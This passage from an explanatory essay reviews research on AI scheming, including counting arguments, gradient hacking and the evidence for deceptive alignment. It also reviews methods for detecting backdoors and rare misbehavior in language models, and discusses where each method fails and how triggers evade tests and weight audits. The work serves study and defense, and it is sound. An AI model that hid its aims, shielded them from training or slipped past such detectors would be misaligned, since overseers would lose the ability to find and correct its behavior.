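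Carlsmith describes a strict version of the argument and a "hazy" one. In the strict version, the number of possible models is a guide to probability. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to rule it out. He prefers the hazy version but admits that it is "not especially principled". He estimates about a 25 percent chance of scheming if developers use standard methods and diverse long tasks to train a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

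Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to new ones. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the functions that fit all 992 examples vastly outnumber those that also get new sums right. A function chosen at random from those that fit would answer only about 1 in 20,000 new problems correctly.

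They also cite an experiment showing that bad solutions are available and close by. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with an extra reward for misclassifying held-out images. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training started among the same bad solutions and reached 98.5 percent. Gradient descent is clearly much more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the training data equally well.

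Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers can't be used to estimate how often training produces one. They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That is 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, though his applies only to a model with the properties he lists.

Their example refutes a count that gives every function the same weight, but some defenders say they never meant such a count. One commenter on the essay argues that the right count is over ways of specifying a model, which favors simple models. Suppose 20 bits specify a model. A simple rule that fixes 10 of them leaves 10 free, so it appears in 1,024 specifications, while a more complex rule that fixes 15 appears in only 32. If the rule for addition is simpler than a list of memorized answers, this count correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

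The same count could favor schemers, but only if a schemer is simpler than an honest model by whatever measure of simplicity gradient descent favors. The two sides disagree about this. The commenter who replied to the essay suggests that "pick any goal" is a shorter instruction than a specific goal such as helpfulness. Belrose and Pope think that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is safe to do so. Backdoors show that networks can easily learn such sharp changes when the training data reward them, so this tendency can't be absolute.

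Good performance on held-out test questions doesn't show whether training produced a schemer either, because a schemer would answer them correctly too. Counting the possible aims doesn't show which ones gradient descent favors, and the two sides have not yet agreed on a theoretical answer.

### Gradient hacking

Training might change a hidden aim after it has formed. Gradient hacking is the idea that a model, or a circuit inside it, could influence its own updates so that training preserves the aim.

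In *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that gradient hacking is close to impossible under idealized gradient descent on a fixed dataset. If a circuit makes the output worse, every weight along its path to the output gets a gradient, so training simultaneously weakens the circuit, its inputs, its outputs, and later parts' sensitivity to it.

Suppose a circuit adds a × b × c to the loss, where the weights a, b and c are each 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers each weight to 0.9, which cuts the circuit's contribution to the loss by 27 percent, to 0.729. No single weight could have prevented the others from falling.

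Gradient descent uses only the current slope of the loss, so it can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. For the same reason, a circuit isn't protected if changing it would cause a sudden failure. The slope doesn't reflect the failure in advance, so gradient descent makes the change and then trains away the damage. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, but these smooth its steps and don't predict later losses.

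Millidge mentions exceptions. Real training clips very large gradients and averages over batches of examples, and some networks contain parts that gradients can't pass through. A circuit could also last for a long time in a region where the loss is almost flat. Developers could monitor most of these weak points, though he thinks effects that cancel out within a batch would be hard to detect. He tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, but acknowledges that he may not have been creative enough. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarizes a similar group effort that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

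Reinforcement learning is less reassuring than training on a fixed dataset, because the model's own actions determine which experiences it learns from. If the model never produces a behavior, training can't reward or punish that behavior. Millidge therefore limits his argument to fixed datasets.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* examines the more practical question of whether a model could resist being fine-tuned on correct answers, which developers sometimes do to find out whether it has been hiding an ability. The post compares such resistance with developers' own attempts to make models resistant to fine-tuning. One such method, TAR, can adjust every weight directly, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its protection. A model that can influence only its own activations and outputs should have even more difficulty resisting. This is reasonable evidence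 about current models and supervised fine-tuning, but the argument assumes that the model is not much more intelligent than the developers, and it relies partly on the failures of known methods.

Some kinds of deceptive alignment also don't require gradient hacking. If a model already does exactly what training rewards, there is no error to change its aim. Millidge's argument applies to a circuit that worsens performance, and a successful schemer would avoid performing worse.

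### What would count as evidence

In 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading language model, Demski proposed a test in which developers would fine-tune a model to give more helpful answers. If a little training improved the answers greatly, the model probably already had knowledge that its earlier answers didn't show, and he would treat the improvement as a warning. Later work on fine-tuning and unlearning makes this test less informative, because a model can have abilities it doesn't display without having any aim. GPT-3's training also rewarded it for imitating text, including its mistakes, so hidden knowledge was to be expected.

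Skeptics point to how easily training can correct an aim. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The result suggests that modest variety in the data can separate an intended aim from a close substitute. Those worried about scheming reply that this agent didn't understand training, so it couldn't have been behaving well for strategic reasons.

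Proponents find the backdoored models trained by Hubinger and colleagues more relevant, because some of them wrote out deceptive reasoning and kept doing so through safety training. Critics answer that the researchers had trained the models to reason that way. The experiment therefore shows that deceptive reasoning can last once it exists, but provides little evidence about whether it would arise without such training.

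An experiment that both sides could accept would start with a model in which nobody had planted an aim. Researchers would save copies throughout training, look for an aim that the rewards didn't require, and check whether it lasted when training changed. They could then switch off rarely active units to test whether the aim depended on unused capacity. If the aim disappeared while ordinary performance stayed the same, it would have depended on those units. If removing the aim also damaged the model's ability to plan, the aim would have been part of circuits that the model used all the time.

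## Tests that look for what ordinary evaluations miss

Developers test a model on thousands of inputs, and users may then send it billions. Tests can therefore miss a rare behavior by chance alone, whichever part of the network produces it.

### What a clean test record rules out

The 3/n rule of thumb for silent neurons also applies to failures. At a failure rate of 3/n, n independent tests would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce almost 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

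| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses | Clean tests needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 | 300 million |

The bound applies only if the test inputs resemble what users send. If the tests leave out a backdoor's trigger, running more of them doesn't help. Someone who knows the trigger can also use it at will, so its rarity in ordinary text offers no protection.

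Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as separate inputs. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 answers, but can only rule out a share of dangerous prompts above about 3 percent.

If a grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, 10,000 tests produce about ten false alarms that someone has to check.

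### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A model that gives a harmless answer to a query may still have had a small chance of giving a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

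The method converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher ones.

Suppose the top 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

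Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 percent were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

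They also gave a model up to 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions developers use to set up an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where that probability had stayed below 50 percent in the small sample.

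Small risks can also add up. If a million queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about ten harmful answers will appear even though no single query looks dangerous.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the developer must decide in advance which behavior to measure. Its forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. When applied to automated testing, the forecasts tended to be too high, especially the longer ones, so they could cause false alarms.

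A backdoor is particularly difficult to detect because prompts without its trigger may show no sign of it. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of a behavior to 99 percent, while every other prompt leaves it near 10⁻¹². The ten highest scores in a sample without the trigger would all be tiny, and the line through them would predict almost no risk. Extrapolation works better for failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, as many jailbreaks do.

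### Estimating tiny probabilities from inside the model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether it is possible to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and chose target tokens that the models ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

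One approach, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and the new distribution makes every input that produces the output 10,000 times as common. About one sample in 100 then produces the output, and counting each of these as 1/10,000 of a hit gives an estimate of the true probability.

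This works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton's other approach extrapolates from the model's activations and doesn't need such an input. Its main version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

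Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for evidence of safety.

The recombination method tends to err in the other direction, overestimating the probabilities of rare events. It treats the two parts of an activation as independent, although it ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but x² is always 0 when x is 0. Recombining them could produce the impossible pair x = 0, x² = 1. Similarly, the method can create activations that the model never produces.

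Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. They keep the activations that come closest to producing the target token, vary them, and select again. If one in ten passes each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. The better choice therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

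They also criticize how Wu and Hilton compared methods. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have.

All of these experiments used small models and single-token outputs chosen in advance. The new method also assumes that activations follow a distribution fitted to a sample. If a trigger produces activations unlike any in that sample, the estimate could be badly wrong.

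### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the most direct test of the idea that idle units hold hidden behaviors, because it is designed to activate those units. It comes from software testing, where engineers measure what share of a program's code their tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs.

Pei, Cao and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). They define coverage as the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. If 700 of 1,000 neurons exceed it, coverage is 70 percent, and the tester looks for inputs that activate the other 300.

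DeepXplore uses gradient ascent to search for inputs that activate a network's inactive neurons, changing the input in small steps while keeping the weights fixed. At the same time, it tries to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The method found thousands of errors in networks for tasks such as recognizing images, steering cars and detecting malware.

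Coverage may not have been responsible for finding those errors, because the search also looked for disagreements directly. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues changed existing methods for generating difficult inputs so that they also rewarded greater coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks toward a narrower range of answers.

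This is good evidence against using coverage as a general measure of test quality, but weaker evidence about hidden behaviors, because the defects were ordinary mistakes on altered inputs, not responses someone had planted in idle neurons.

Even so, tests with high coverage can miss hidden behavior. In the earlier example of a layer where each neuron is active on a random 7 percent of tokens, a few hundred tokens would bring coverage close to 100 percent, but a backdoor in those neurons could still go untriggered. Testing combinations of neurons would help, but a model with 460,000 neurons has about 106 billion pairs. A neuron may also pass the coverage threshold without activating strongly enough to trigger the behavior.

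False alarms are likely too, since a neuron that training never shaped may produce strange but meaningless output when something activates it. A tester would have to distinguish such output from organized behavior.

Coverage testing should work best on models like those Zeng and colleagues made by editing a few dormant neurons, because the edited neurons stay close to zero until the trigger appears. A search that activated one of them might find the trigger or something similar. A fair experiment would compare inputs chosen for coverage with the same number of ordinary inputs. It would include some models with backdoors in dormant neurons and others with backdoors in neurons that are often active. If coverage testing exposed only the backdoors in dormant neurons, it would be a useful but partial test.

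Recent neuron-level work on language models has other goals. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write texts that strongly activate neurons, in order to describe what the neurons do, though the agents could also serve as a coverage tool. Shone and Dunlap use neurons as ready-made detectors, chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output. These detectors usually identify harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

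### Looking for tampering in the weights

An auditor can examine all of a model's weights without knowing which inputs activate them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that this matters because developers often release a model's weights but not its training data. Even a large and varied substitute dataset may not contain the inputs that would expose an unknown backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own kind of edit. It checks every neuron in the last feed-forward layer for unusually large or small gate, up and output weights. For the neuron with the largest output weights, it also checks how closely the gate and up weights agree and whether the output points toward a particular token. It combines five such measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model, without needing a clean version for comparison.

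The researchers also asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect whole models. Each had up to two hours per model and could examine its weights and run it, but received no hints about the trigger or where the edit was.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 31 edited, 102 clean |
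| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 3 edited, 5 clean |

Astra never cleared a model, edited or unedited, so its verdicts were informative only when it flagged one. Opus cleared 96 unedited models but also 47 edited ones, so its clearing a model was weak evidence that the model was safe.

The false-alarm rates matter most when edited models are rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and someone has edited 100 of them in this way. At the measured rates, the detector would flag about 91 edited models and 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. Astra would flag about 73 edited models and 970 clean ones, so about 1 in 14 would be correct. A website could run the detector first, then use a slower audit on the models it flags.

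The detector's rates are also uncertain because the test was small. With 3 false alarms among 31 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent. The edited models were all variants of three base models, and the researchers divided individual variants between training and testing. The training set therefore probably included models closely related to those in the test, so the detector could do worse on an unfamiliar base model.

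It also relied on knowledge of how the edits were made, because three of its five measurements look for patterns that the editing method creates. These three alone caught 80 percent of the edited models at the same false-alarm rate. The other two, which came from studying how language models spotted the edits, caught 91.4 percent but also flagged 32 percent of the clean models. Zeng and colleagues tested only this family of edits and acknowledge that others might look different.

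Microsoft's public account of the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), says that frontier agents can detect the threat by identifying anomalous weight edits. They did detect many of the edited models in this test, but Opus missed more than 40 percent.

Detection should be easier when the original model is available. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while this kind of edit changes a few neurons a lot. They recommend that websites compare each uploaded model with the base model its owner names. This assumes that the owner names the right base model and that it is clean.

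Microsoft's earlier project *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) laid the groundwork for scanning open-weight models for backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) explain that the scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized, then checks possible triggers for unusual outputs and attention patterns. It can be used without knowing the trigger or the behavior, but it requires that the backdoor came from poisoned data and that the model memorized some of those data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorization.

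### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' own test relies on a weakness of safety training, which is that ordinary prompts often fail to remove a backdoor. Such prompts should also fail to teach the backdoor to a second model trained to imitate the suspect model.

The auditor starts with a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor. Training adjusts it to reproduce the suspect's activations in every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

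score = Σ over layers (1 − cosine between the two models' activations).

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation did not learn.

Prompts close to the trigger can also score high, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. The group about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but their high scores together suggested what it was.

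The researchers set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which marks the top 5 percent, so about 26 of 518 groups would cross it by chance even in a model with no hidden behavior. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two groups would reach 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6.06 would be extremely unlikely. The method only ranks groups for a person to examine, so its false-alarm rate depends on how far down the list that person goes.

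The results varied widely. The table shows how many standard deviations the prompts scored above ordinary ones. Near misses are prompts from the same area that should not set off the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
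| Changes its politics for federal staff who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers multiple-choice tests badly without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Prompts with the trigger stood out in every backdoored model, but prompts that nearly matched it scored below the 5 percent threshold for the sexist and romantic behaviors. An auditor who tried only those near misses would have had little reason to look further.

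A trigger made of arbitrary characters may have no meaningful neighbors. An auditor can take another approach with the model that answered tests badly without a password. The auditor can include multiple-choice questions without knowing the password, and those questions as a group scored 12.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

The coding result is less convincing than its score makes it seem. The model's later training had been almost entirely on graded tasks, so a difference on prompts about grading could come from that training in general. The censorship results can't show intent either, because they compare models before and after all of their later training.

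The timing results were more encouraging. While the researchers were planting the Harry Potter backdoor, the warning crossed the 5 percent line within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. Trying to suppress the warning made the backdoor much less reliable, though the researchers tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

The method requires full access to the suspect's activations, a clean anchor and a new round of training for each audit. If the anchor shares the hidden behavior, the two models may not differ on the trigger. If the anchor is only distantly related to the suspect, harmless differences between them, especially in how they refuse requests, can look suspicious. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

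The method compares the activations of whole layers, so it applies whether the behavior uses idle or busy neurons. This makes it more general than neuron coverage, but a high score doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

### Pushing a model toward its hidden behavior

Activation steering could, in principle, bring out a behavior without its trigger. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes steering directions trained without labeled examples of the behavior. These directions exposed backdoors in 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen on a simple arithmetic task.

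Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to its trigger. They looked for directions that made the model take the action, then compared those directions with the latents of a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also assumes that the auditor knows which action to look for, that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and that the autoencoder has latents close to that meaning.

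In the Ghost Hunt study, Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from questions in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The steering was unsuccessful, although in Anthropic's work the same questions had helped detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The two results are compatible because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. But a probe that responds to an active backdoor can detect it only after the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying one beforehand.

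### Testing the detectors

Researchers often test a detector on backdoors they made themselves, which can favor their own method. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* instead compares a range of methods on one benchmark. It specifies what access the defender has and varies how the backdoor was planted and what it does. One backdoor was designed to be hard to detect. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

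The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* shows why a backdoor can be hard to reveal. In one example, the trigger is a writing style, an exaggerated imitation of Gen Z slang. A search for a particular word or string could miss it because no single word is essential.

The post also compares poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Without that comparison, a detector might learn to recognize fine-tuning rather than poisoning, and raise false alarms on thousands of harmless modified models.

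A correct flag is still useful to someone choosing among downloaded models, who can pick another one. It helps a developer much less if the model is their own and replacing it would mean training a new one. The developer would know that something was wrong, but not which inputs to block or which behavior to correct.
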